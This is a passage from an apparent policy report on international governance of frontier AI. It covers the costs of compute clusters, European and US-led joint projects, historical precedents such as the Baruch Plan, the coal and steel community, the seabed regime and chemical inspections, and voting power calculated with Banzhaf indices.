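| 2025 | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | $20.6 billion |

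Several rich countries could afford these sums together. But each sum covers only one training run or one cluster, and a frontier company also pays for experiments, failed attempts and staff. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is almost nine times what the Blueprint estimates that year's leading cluster will cost. Abecassis and colleagues warn that their method is unreliable, and they cite other forecasts that are many times higher.

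The Blueprint relies on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, being ready by 2027. According to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), the EU opened its call for these sites, now seven, only at the end of July 2026, which makes 2027 look very optimistic. Five sites would have about 500,000 chips, and even if each chip matched two H100s, the partnership would have less compute than OpenAI had in 2025. It would also have to buy the chips mostly from American companies, so the US Commerce Department could stop the project by refusing export licences.

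A single training run is a much smaller obstacle. One gigafactory with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations, more than most of this year's Claude models needed, in about 12 days at full speed, or perhaps a month in practice. So the partnership could probably train a frontier-size model soon after its first site opened.

The partnership would then need to know how to train its model well, and the leading companies keep their best methods secret. The Blueprint proposes recruiting researchers, and finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited in machine learning come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who grew up in France or India and now work for American companies, and the partnership would have to persuade them to leave. Citations also measure published research, so they are a poor guide to who knows the secret methods.

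Building a joint model that trails the frontier by a few months is a realistic goal, but staying that close would be harder, especially if the leading companies' own AI systems keep speeding up their research. Members could also download another developer's open model for free. The Blueprint says in one place that such models lag the best closed ones by more than six months, and in another that some are only three months behind in certain abilities. If the shorter figure is right, a joint model might be no better than a free one. Members would then be paying for control rather than for a frontier model, since no foreign government could withdraw the joint model or embed its own values in it. That control may be worth several billion dollars a year to a defence ministry.

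### Macron's proposal and the European laboratory

President Macron brought a similar idea to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He said nobody wanted to be a vassal of the great powers and asked countries to pool money and computing power to build an open-source frontier model (정, *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*, 2026). Three days later he called for an "international organisation" on AI (Noovo Info, *IA*, 2026).

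In November Macron set a target of one gigawatt of European computing capacity by the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years, according to *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026). That is about half the power OpenAI's data centres drew at the end of 2025, and the five-year cost is roughly what OpenAI is spending on compute in one year.

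On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the first joint project, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), with the European Commission (Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026)). EFAI will be a non-profit research laboratory that combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years (Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026)). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion and an expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

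Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an article written by AI agents, gives the computing time as 100 million GPU-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night. If the chips are similar to H100s, OpenAI had about 150 times as much compute at the end of 2025. Le Fil IA also reports that the laboratory will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. A new approach is probably its best chance of mattering, given its limited resources.

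EFAI is closer to CERN than to the frontier model Macron described in September. Its seven founding states are all in the EU, whereas the Blueprint's contributors also work in Canada, South Korea and Britain. Its budget is less than half what the Blueprint expects a single leading training run to cost in 2027, although that budget may not include the public computing time.

### An alliance led by Washington

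Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading Western companies. It would begin with one jointly funded cluster and one frontier model. If that went well, the partners would build larger clusters and gradually bring in the remaining private and national projects, partly by giving the partnership first claim on new chips.

Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads the work and allied countries pay for different levels of access. The US government would consult its partners but make the decisions itself. He thinks this is more realistic than voting, which could end in deadlock or leave the US outvoted. The clusters would be in the United States, under American security. Using his own judgement, he ranks the alliance against private projects and a purely national one, and places it first for legitimacy, safety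 and keeping the peace, second for security and last for feasibility.

The allies would gain access and influence but no share in control, so a government worried about dependence on American AI would mostly be exchanging an informal dependence for a contractual one. The allies could complain, or leave and take their money and chip supplies with them. The United States could also expel a partner, as it expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada gave scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, and that the United States refused them access to the bomb after the war.

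Belfield suggests the allies could bargain for better terms by threatening to build their own project. He doubts they would carry out the threat, because Japan and South Korea rely on American protection.

### One project or several

All the designs that merge existing projects assume that having fewer projects is better. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined that assumption for the West and found it "very unclear" whether merging would help. It tentatively concluded that merging would do harm, mainly because one project would hold so much power. Forethought's 2026 plan leans towards an international project in which several governments would have votes, which would partly address that concern, but it leaves open whether well-regulated private companies would be better.

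A merger would end the competition between companies such as OpenAI and Google, removing one reason to skip safety tests. Researchers who now work for rivals could examine the same model and share what they found. Forethought thinks the gain could be modest, since regulation could also restrain several separate companies. Companies also compete on safety in some ways, by looking for flaws in each other's models and publishing safety research to appear responsible. Even Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety.

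If American companies combined their chips, their lead over China might grow, giving them more time for precautions. But China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying to slow the American one, for example by blockading Taiwan. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it hard to order a pause.

The number of projects also affects the chance that something goes wrong. Suppose that five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a disaster, independently of one another. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. A single project with an 8% chance, four times that of each company, would still be safer than the five together. But companies that use similar methods may share flaws, so their risks may not be independent. If all five had identical flaws, the total risk would be 2%, and merging the companies would not reduce it.

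A single project also has no rival with the skill to notice its mistakes. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a careless project under the US government could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. Her remedies include a board of technical experts with legal power to block the training of new models, and a way for staff to trigger an emergency pause. These checks would operate inside the project, where leaders who want results might resist them.

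Theft involves a similar tradeoff. A single project has fewer systems to defend and can use a government's best security, but a thief who gets in takes everything, so foreign intelligence agencies would try harder and sooner to break in. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. Belfield draws the opposite lesson from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project who passed its work to the Soviet Union. A multinational project would have more governments to vet, and strict vetting would exclude some of the foreign researchers it needed.

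With less competition, customers might also pay more and wait longer for new models. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the single project's models and sell access to them. But the project could withdraw that permission, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its products to survive.

### Why a club may add a racer

The five developers with the most compute are all American. MAGIC would replace them and their Chinese rivals with one project. The Intelsat plan and Belfield's alliance would combine at least the Western developers. The countries behind the Blueprint have no comparable developers to merge, and their partnership would not limit other developers, so if it succeeded there would be one more frontier project.

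Abecassis and colleagues expect benefits that could make up for this. A partnership known for careful work might attract researchers who dislike the big companies, which would then have to improve their own standards to keep staff. Members would also have more influence in negotiations over AI rules. Both effects depend on the partnership getting close to the frontier, where it would also put the most pressure on the leaders. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, with enmity at 0.5, a new rival that cut the leader's advantage from 0.4 to 0.1 would lower the leader's safety level from 0.8 to 0.2.

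The newcomer has this effect only if it becomes the leader's closest rival. OpenAI and Google are already so close in computing power that a European project some months behind would probably not change how either behaves. It would still be another place where an accident or theft could happen. If it released its models openly, as Macron proposed, every other developer could use them, including states that had refused all limits.

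European leaders already describe their efforts as a race. The day after EFAI's launch, eight large European companies pledged to work together on AI projects, and Macron said he was convinced that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. A club could reduce racing if its members offered to accept the same training limits they wanted from Washington and Beijing, and to stop their own project if the others stopped theirs. That offer would matter more once the members had a serious project, but they would then lose more by stopping it.

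## Earlier attempts to put industries under international control

If a European club offered to stop its AI project when the United States and China stopped theirs, the three would have to agree on who stopped first. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar question in 1946, when they discussed international control of nuclear energy. Governments later set up international bodies to control coal and steel, deep-seabed minerals, and chemical plants. These attempts show what companies and states have been willing to give up, although none of the industries was much like AI.

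### Nuclear energy and the Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the State Department asked five consultants how an international body could control the technology. They included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from General Electric and Monsanto. After seven weeks, they concluded in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer et al., 1946) that inspection alone would fail. The report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials who oversaw it.

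They reasoned from the fact that the same reactor can make electricity and plutonium for bombs. If countries could run such reactors for peaceful purposes, inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended. If only an international authority could run them, inspectors would just have to find any reactor that did not belong to the authority. A uranium mine outside the authority's control would likewise be a clear warning sign, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore.

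The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control all the world's uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material for bombs, and nobody else could do research on atomic explosives. With a licence, countries and companies could still use radioactive materials in medicine, operate small research reactors and build some types of power station. Barnard and colleagues expected the Authority's own plants to generate about half of all nuclear power.

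They wanted the Authority to do research because they thought a body that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise a new danger. They also wanted it to spread its plants among many countries, because it could not defend a plant against the host government. If one government seized the plants on its territory, other countries would still have similar ones.

The consultants' plan rested partly on a mistaken belief that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it useless for bombs unless someone reversed the process in a large and difficult operation. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this is not technically possible, so some of the power stations that the plan left to countries and companies would have been much more dangerous than the consultants thought. However, they expected the line between safe and dangerous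 work to move, and they gave the Authority the job of redrawing it. An AI regulator would be doing the same job if it lowered its compute threshold as algorithms improved.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept much of the consultants' design but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added punishments for violations, and in his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he insisted that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union would have lost its power to block UN Security Council action on nuclear violations.

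Baruch's critics thought the veto was the wrong issue to focus on. The commentator Walter Lippmann and Dean Acheson, the official who had overseen the consultants, argued that it would hardly matter once a great power broke the treaty. The other countries would then have to decide whether to threaten war, and they could do that without a Security Council vote.

The order of the steps mattered more. Both American plans left the exact timetable to negotiation, but they would have dealt with raw materials first and bombs last.

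| Stage | What the Soviet Union would give up | What the United States would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and control of raw materials | Secrecy about its uranium and access to its territory | Some scientific information and control of its own uranium |
| Control of production | The right to build its own plants for bomb material | Its existing plants and the knowledge of how to run them |
| Control of explosives | The right to develop a bomb | Its bombs and the knowledge of how to make them |

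If talks collapsed after the survey, the United States would still have its bombs and would know where the Soviet uranium was. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could leave at that point and lose very little. But Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a capable rival up to a year out of five.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days after Baruch's speech. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

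Stalin later moved a little towards accepting inspection. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his papers, he approved a proposal in November 1946 for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, earlier than most American officials expected.

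Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the Soviet Union would have seen any inspection thorough enough to reassure the United States as a threat to its survival. They also found that American support was shallow. Many officials thought the US monopoly would last for years, and some backed international control only if it required no real compromise from the United States. They warn against drawing firm conclusions from a single case in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

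An AI treaty would raise the same problem of who goes first. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues begins with chip registration. The United States and China would register at the same time, but China would reveal more because outsiders already know far more about American chips than about Chinese ones. If the treaty then collapsed, American companies would still have their lead. China could reasonably ask for something in return at the same stage, such as a pause in the largest American training runs.

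In other ways the comparison with nuclear energy is poor. Governments owned the nuclear industry in 1946 and it had few customers, whereas private companies develop AI and people already use it throughout the economy. A uranium mine outside the Authority's control would have been an obvious violation, but a data centre full of AI chips has many lawful uses. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Once a country can retaliate against any attack, more atomic bombs bring it little benefit, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful.

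Some of the differences make agreement on AI easier. The great powers know more about each other than they did in 1946, and their economic systems are less opposed. But the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the technology could do, and no AI accident has had a comparable effect.

### Coal and steel in Europe

In 1951, five years after Baruch's speech, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty that put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. The treaty founded the European Coal and Steel Community, whose executive, the High Authority, could make decisions that bound companies directly and could fine them. The Authority could also raise money through a levy of up to 1% on the value of coal and steel production, so it did not depend on annual contributions from governments.

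Under Article 54 of the treaty (translation published by CVCE, 1997), the High Authority could require companies to submit their investment programmes in advance. It could then give a reasoned opinion on a programme, which it would send to the company and its government, and it had to publish a list of its opinions. Normally a company was free to ignore the opinion.

An unfavourable opinion was binding only if the High Authority found that a project would need subsidies, protection or discrimination that broke the treaty. The company could then fund the project only with its own money. For example, a steelmaker planning a mill with 40 million francs of its own money and 60 million from a bank could spend only the 40 million. If it borrowed and spent the other 60 million anyway, the High Authority could fine it up to that amount.

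The High Authority seems to have used this ban rarely, if ever. According to Alter and Steinberg's *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (2007), it had many possible grounds for doing so: France gave its steel companies cheap loans with state guarantees, West Germany offered tax credits and easy borrowing, and Italy kept special protections beyond the agreed five years. Governments often broke Community rules to support their companies, and the High Authority could not make them stop.

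In practice, Article 54 worked mainly as a way to make companies disclose their investments. The ECSC High Authority's *Decision No 22-66* (1966) updated reporting rules that dated from 1955, and the European Commission's *Commission Decision No 3010/91/ECSC* (1991) shows that steel companies still had to report their investments almost forty years after the Community began.

Other powers of the High Authority also proved weaker than they looked. Companies had to publish their prices and stick to them, but by 1954 most did not. The High Authority responded by letting them deviate by up to 2.5%, but the Community's court ruled this illegal. Alter and Steinberg describe the Community as mainly a "paper tiger" and find it ironic that the court enforced the rules against the High Authority more effectively than anyone enforced them against the companies.

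In 1959 coal prices fell and the High Authority asked governments to declare a "manifest crisis", which would have let it set production quotas. The three smallest members wanted its help, but West Germany, France and Italy refused. Governments accepted quotas for steel in 1980, when a worldwide glut was ruining producers in every member state. They let the treaty expire in 2002, long after the Community's court, assembly and executive had become institutions of the wider European Union.

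The members of the European Coal and Steel Community had reasons to join that don't apply to AI. The Western Allies controlled West German heavy industry after the war, and the United States was planning to restore German sovereignty. France wanted to keep some influence over German steel, and West Germany preferred shared rules to rules that applied only to Germans. The United States is under no such foreign control, so joining a similar body for AI would mean giving up freedom it now has, rather than replacing one form of supervision with another.

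Article 54 would also affect AI companies unevenly. A ban on outside finance would barely slow Google or Meta, which have other income, but it would force OpenAI to cut its plans. The test would need to change, because whether a data centre is subsidised doesn't determine whether the models trained there are dangerous. A minor rule that would transfer well allowed companies to sue the High Authority for damages if a breach of professional secrecy harmed them. AI developers might be more willing to admit inspectors if they had the same right.

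### Minerals on the deep seabed

Industrial states rejected a more ambitious scheme for the seabed. In 1970 the UN General Assembly declared that the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction was the common heritage of mankind. Companies hoped to mine it for potato-sized lumps of rock containing nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, put all such mining under an International Seabed Authority. It also created the Enterprise, an international company that would do its own mining.

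A company that wanted to mine had to submit an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would choose one half to reserve for the Enterprise or a developing country. This gave the company a reason to divide the area fairly, since it did not know which half it would keep.

The company also had to sell its mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy an equivalent on the open market. This duty ended ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. If the company used a supplier's equipment, it needed the supplier's written promise to sell to the Enterprise on the same terms. A similar rule for AI would make OpenAI sell its training methods to an international laboratory, and might make Nvidia sell the laboratory the chips.

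A third rule limited seabed production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Each year, seabed miners could supply an amount of nickel equal to all the growth in world demand in the five years before mining began, plus 60% of the growth after that. If demand rose by 30,000 tonnes a year, the ceiling in the fifth year of mining would be 5 × 30,000 + 0.6 × 5 × 30,000, or 240,000 tonnes.

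The United States voted against the convention in April 1982, along with Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. Britain and West Germany abstained and later declined to sign. President Reagan objected to the production limits, the forced sale of technology, and a clause that would have let three-quarters of the members change the mining rules for everyone after a review. A 1980 US law already allowed the government to license American companies to mine the deep seabed.

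By late 1993, sixty states had ratified the convention, almost all of them developing countries. Few had the money or technology to mine the seabed. To persuade the industrial states to join, governments adopted a second agreement in July 1994 that rewrote the mining rules.

| Rule | 1982 convention | 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Compulsory sale to the Enterprise | No compulsory sale; the Enterprise buys on the market or through joint ventures |
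| Production | Ceiling linked to demand for nickel | No ceiling; trade rules limit subsidies |
| The Enterprise | States must fund its first mine | No duty to fund it; it starts through joint ventures |
| Annual fee before production | $1 million | None at that level; the Authority sets a fee later |
| Reserved areas | Half of each site | Kept, with changes |

The new agreement also gave groups of states with a special interest, such as the largest investors, the power to block decisions. Britain, Germany, Japan and most other industrial countries then joined, and the convention now has about 170 parties. The United States signed the 1994 agreement, but the Senate has never approved the convention.

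The International Seabed Authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts, but by the end of 2025 no company had mined commercially under its rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a 1980 US law on seabed mining, and The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for one through its American subsidiary within days. A company can therefore try to bypass the Authority through a country that has not accepted its rules, even after most countries have.

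Seabed mining was easier to put under international control than AI would be, for two reasons. No state owned the deep seabed, so none had to let an outside body control an industry on its territory. The industry also barely existed, and companies lost little by waiting because mines on land could supply the same metals. Frontier AI is already a large industry, and most of it is in the United States.

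### Inspection of chemical plants

Governments have accepted international inspection of private industry on a large scale under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. It bans chemical weapons and has 193 member states. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined. By July 2023, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes.

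Many ordinary products share ingredients with chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them, and adds a general category for factories that make other organic chemicals.

| Type of plant | Typical level at which inspections apply | Notice before arrival | Normal maximum visit |
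|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, such as ingredients for nerve agents with limited industrial use | 10 tonnes a year for most chemicals | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, such as phosgene, which industry uses to make plastics | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies keep their plants, choose their products and need no international licence for ordinary production. They give their governments yearly figures, which the governments pass to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). During an inspection, managers can cover equipment or limit access to protect trade secrets, as long as they show in another way that the plant is following the rules.

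The OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections in 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted its work. With roughly 5,000 plants open to inspection, that averages about one visit per plant every twenty years, although inspectors visit the riskier plants more often. The convention also limits how many inspections each country can receive. For the two lower-risk groups of plants, the annual limit is three plus 5% of the number of sites the country has declared, up to a maximum of twenty. A country with 100 such sites could receive eight inspections a year, while one with 1,000 could receive twenty, covering 2% of its sites.

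Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice. No member had used this right by the end of 2025, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would embarrass the accuser. The United States weakened the system when it passed a law to carry out the convention. The law lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples from American sites to laboratories abroad.

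Routine industrial inspections were unlikely to catch a government determined to hide chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared its stockpile, yet its forces used sarin in 2017, and investigators from the OPCW, which implements the convention, also blamed them for several chlorine attacks. The convention's schedules of controlled chemicals do not include chlorine because it is so widely used in water treatment and industry.

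American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention and helped negotiators test inspection methods. They did not sell nerve agents, so the ban cost them almost nothing. Members had agreed to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out, and the industry's trade association warned that American companies could lose as much as $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected the treaty.

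AI companies would have less to gain from a similar agreement if it limited the general capability of their models, since that is what they sell. A ban on helping people make biological weapons, which Amodei proposed to the Security Council, would be closer to the chemical example, because no developer earns much from such help and most already try to prevent it.

Inspectors would also find AI harder to test than chemicals. A chemist can identify sarin in a sample, whereas evaluators may fail to find a dangerous ability in a model that has it. A company could also copy a model to another site much faster than it could move a chemical plant. Dafoe argues in *AI Governance* that arms control is especially difficult when people cannot separate a technology's civilian and military uses, and the schedules show how much effort that separation took even for chemicals. But frontier AI has far fewer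 large sites than the chemical industry, so inspectors could visit each one monthly or keep staff there permanently.

### The UN code for transnational corporations

The United Nations also tried to write rules for large companies in every industry. It set up a Commission on Transnational Corporations in 1974, after the American company ITT had tried to prevent Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile. Negotiators began work on a code of conduct in 1977. Developing countries wanted binding duties for companies, while industrial countries wanted a voluntary code that would also protect investors, especially when governments seized their property. By the time negotiators gave up in 1992, many developing countries were competing for foreign investment and signing treaties to protect it. The industrial countries had adopted voluntary guidelines through the OECD in 1976, which still exist.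 The Paris declaration of November 2026 is also voluntary.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Scope | Membership | What companies had to give up | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | All dangerous nuclear work | None, as states never adopted it | Control of dangerous plants and materials | No authority of this kind; international nuclear inspection came later, in a weaker form |
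| Coal and Steel Community | Two industries | Six states at first | Investment plans, price data and, in some cases, outside finance | Its institutions, within the EU |
| Seabed regime | Minerals beyond national jurisdiction | About 60 states in 1993, about 170 now | Under the 1982 rules, technology, output and half of each site; now mainly half of each site | The Authority and its exploration contracts |
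| Chemical inspections | Plants handling certain chemicals | 193 states | Production data and access to sites | Nearly all of the system |
| UN code | Conduct of companies in all industries | None | Nothing, as governments never agreed | Voluntary OECD guidelines |

None of these bodies combined worldwide membership with strong powers over an industry that already mattered to the leading states. The Coal and Steel Community had strong formal powers but only six members. Almost every state has joined the chemical weapons treaty, but it leaves companies in charge of their plants. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and the Baruch Plan might have failed even with weaker powers because Stalin wanted a bomb. Still, proposals such as MAGIC, a body that would own all advanced AI worldwide, would require a combination that governments have not accepted before.

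States and companies gave up more when they received something in exchange at about the same time. West Germany regained control of its industry as it accepted the High Authority, and chemical companies protected their exports by accepting inspectors. The Soviet Union, by contrast, would have had to open its territory years before the United States gave up its bombs. An AI agreement could follow the chemical example by using the trade rules that Trager and colleagues propose.

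That incentive might not be enough for the United States. In 1994 the other governments met most of the American objections to the seabed rules, and the United States still did not join. Similar concessions on AI could bring in many more members but not the United States, where most of the computers are.

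## Votes, vetoes and the danger of concentrated power

In 1994, governments gave the largest investors in seabed mining the power to block decisions in order to win over the United States and other industrial countries. The founders of an AI body would probably have to offer the United States and China a similar power. Other countries' power would then depend on the voting rules, and the number of votes a country has can be a poor measure of its power.

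### What a vote is worth

Suppose a body has four members. A has 40 votes, B has 30, C has 20 and D has 10, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The Banzhaf index, named after an American lawyer who used it in the 1960s to criticise local voting systems, measures how often each member's vote is decisive. The calculation covers every group with enough votes to pass a proposal. A member is decisive in a group if the group would lose without it, and a member's index is its share of all such cases.

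| Winning group | Votes | Members whose departure would make it lose |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 60 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 90 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 70 | A, C |
| B, C, D | 60 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 100 | None |

A accounts for five of the 12 cases in the last column, B and C for three each, and D for one, so their index values are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. B has 50% more votes than C but no more power, because B's extra votes never change a result.

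If A and B each gain a veto, their 70 votes let them pass anything they agree on, and nothing can pass without both of them. The winning groups are AB, ABC, ABD and ABCD. Each would lose if A or B left, but not if C or D did. A and B therefore have an index of 1/2 each, while C and D have no power despite holding 30% of the votes.

A higher quota can protect large members without making small ones irrelevant. If a proposal needs 71 votes and nobody has a formal veto, A and B can each still block anything, but their combined 70 votes are one short, so they need C or D to pass a proposal. The index becomes 3/8 each for A and B, and 1/8 each for C and D.

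A small member can also end up with no voting power by accident. In the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1972, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Proposals from the Commission needed 12 votes to pass. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other countries in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number.

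The index measures only the power that the rules provide. It treats every group as equally likely, whereas real governments have allies and rivals. A country without a decisive vote can still persuade others or threaten to leave.

### Two governments with vetoes

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would start as the only members of the Executive Council, and both would have a veto. Each would have an index of 1/2, and every other country that signed would have an index of zero. The Council would set policy and the budget, appoint the head of the technical body, approve surprise inspections and judge disputes. It could invite other governments to its discussions, but they would have no vote.

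The Council could also amend the treaty for everyone. Suppose Brazil joined, and the United States and China later agreed to restrict the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. Brazil could recommend something else, but the Council would not have to adopt it. To leave, Brazil would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable every chip cluster large enough to need monitoring.

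Scher and colleagues justify the design by arguing that no agreement could work without both countries and that a small group can react faster. They expect the group to add members with significant power or influence over AI development. If each new member also received a veto, decisions would become much harder to reach. With five veto-holding members, only one of the 32 possible combinations of yes and no votes would pass a proposal.

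When the United States and China disagreed, the existing rules would stay in force. That default favours whichever government wants looser training limits, because a fixed limit restricts less as algorithms improve. A government could refuse every reduction and so weaken the ban without breaking the treaty.

Either government could also shield itself. If Washington suspected a secret data centre in China, Beijing could refuse to approve a surprise inspection, and later block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Baruch wanted to rule out this kind of protection for nuclear violations. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection that one member demands goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's own Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it.

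The draft partly makes up for this by giving the United States and China all the technical body's information and leaving their intelligence agencies free to watch each other. Most other countries have no comparable agencies, so they would have to trust what the two governments told them.

### Three existing voting systems

| Body | What a decision needs | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States |
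| Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | On most matters, a simple majority of the votes cast by its 35 members | Nobody |
| International Monetary Fund (IMF), most important decisions | 85% of votes, weighted mainly by financial contributions | The United States, with about 16.5% |

The Security Council's ten elected members have some power, unlike C and D in the example, because the five permanent members need four more votes. If an abstention counts as a refusal, 848 groups of countries could pass a resolution. Each permanent member is decisive in all of them, while each elected member is decisive only in the 84 that include it and exactly three other elected members. The index is therefore 16.7% for each permanent member and 1.7% for each elected one.

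Forethought lists Security Council stalemate as a weakness of any UN-led AI project, though it thinks such a project would have more legitimacy than a coalition of democracies and a better chance of including China. The Council's permanent seats also reflect the outcome of the Second World War. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands matter to chip production but have no permanent seats.

Scher and colleagues say their Executive Council follows the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) board, but that board has many more members and no vetoes. The outgoing board picks 13 members, mainly from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to three, even though Russia and China voted against. An AI body could likewise guarantee the leading countries a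 seat without letting any of them block a decision. However, the IAEA board cannot force a country to comply, and when it refers a case to the UN Security Council, any permanent member can veto action.

An AI body that copied the IMF might base votes on compute instead of money. Epoch AI attributes 72% of AI compute to the United States, which would therefore win every vote under simple majority rule and have an index of 1. Under an 85% rule, it would need partners to pass a decision. But China, with about 10%, could not block a decision that everyone else supported, so it would have little reason to join. Weighted votes can also become outdated. IMF members agreed in 2010 to give more weight to emerging economies, but the change took effect only in 2016, after the US Congress approved it.

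### Countries with little say

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, about three in five UN members, belonged to none of seven major AI initiatives outside the UN. Most of these countries are in the Global South. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that companies and campaigners take part in many of these talks, but governments still set the agenda, negotiate and carry out the results. A country therefore has no one to represent it if its government is absent.

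In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that poorer countries should try to influence the technology now, even though poverty and armed conflict already take up most of their governments' attention. Companies in rich countries might use AI for telemarketing and IT work that they now send abroad. Repressive governments could use it to stay in power, and wars could become more destructive. Countries with weak institutions would find these harms harder to resist.

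The governments of developing countries mostly ask for a share in the technology. In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the UN General Assembly on helping developing countries build AI capacity. African leaders meeting in Kigali the next year proposed a $60 billion AI fund. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues suggest reserving some computing capacity for the Global South at subsidised prices, although they expect it would be hard to make sure it reached the right people.

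Whoever supplies cheap computing can cut it off, so a country with access but no vote depends on the supplier. But equal votes for all countries would let the more than 130 countries of the Global South outvote those that own nearly all the hardware. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* tentatively recommends major benefits for countries outside the project and fixed voting power rather than one vote per country or one vote per person.

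The fund that helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer has a committee of seven developing and seven developed countries. A contested decision needs a majority of each group, so developing countries have a collective veto but no individual ones. This works for a fund because developed countries decide how much to pay in. The United States would take a much bigger risk if it accepted the same rule for stopping an American training run.

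### How a controlling body could abuse its power

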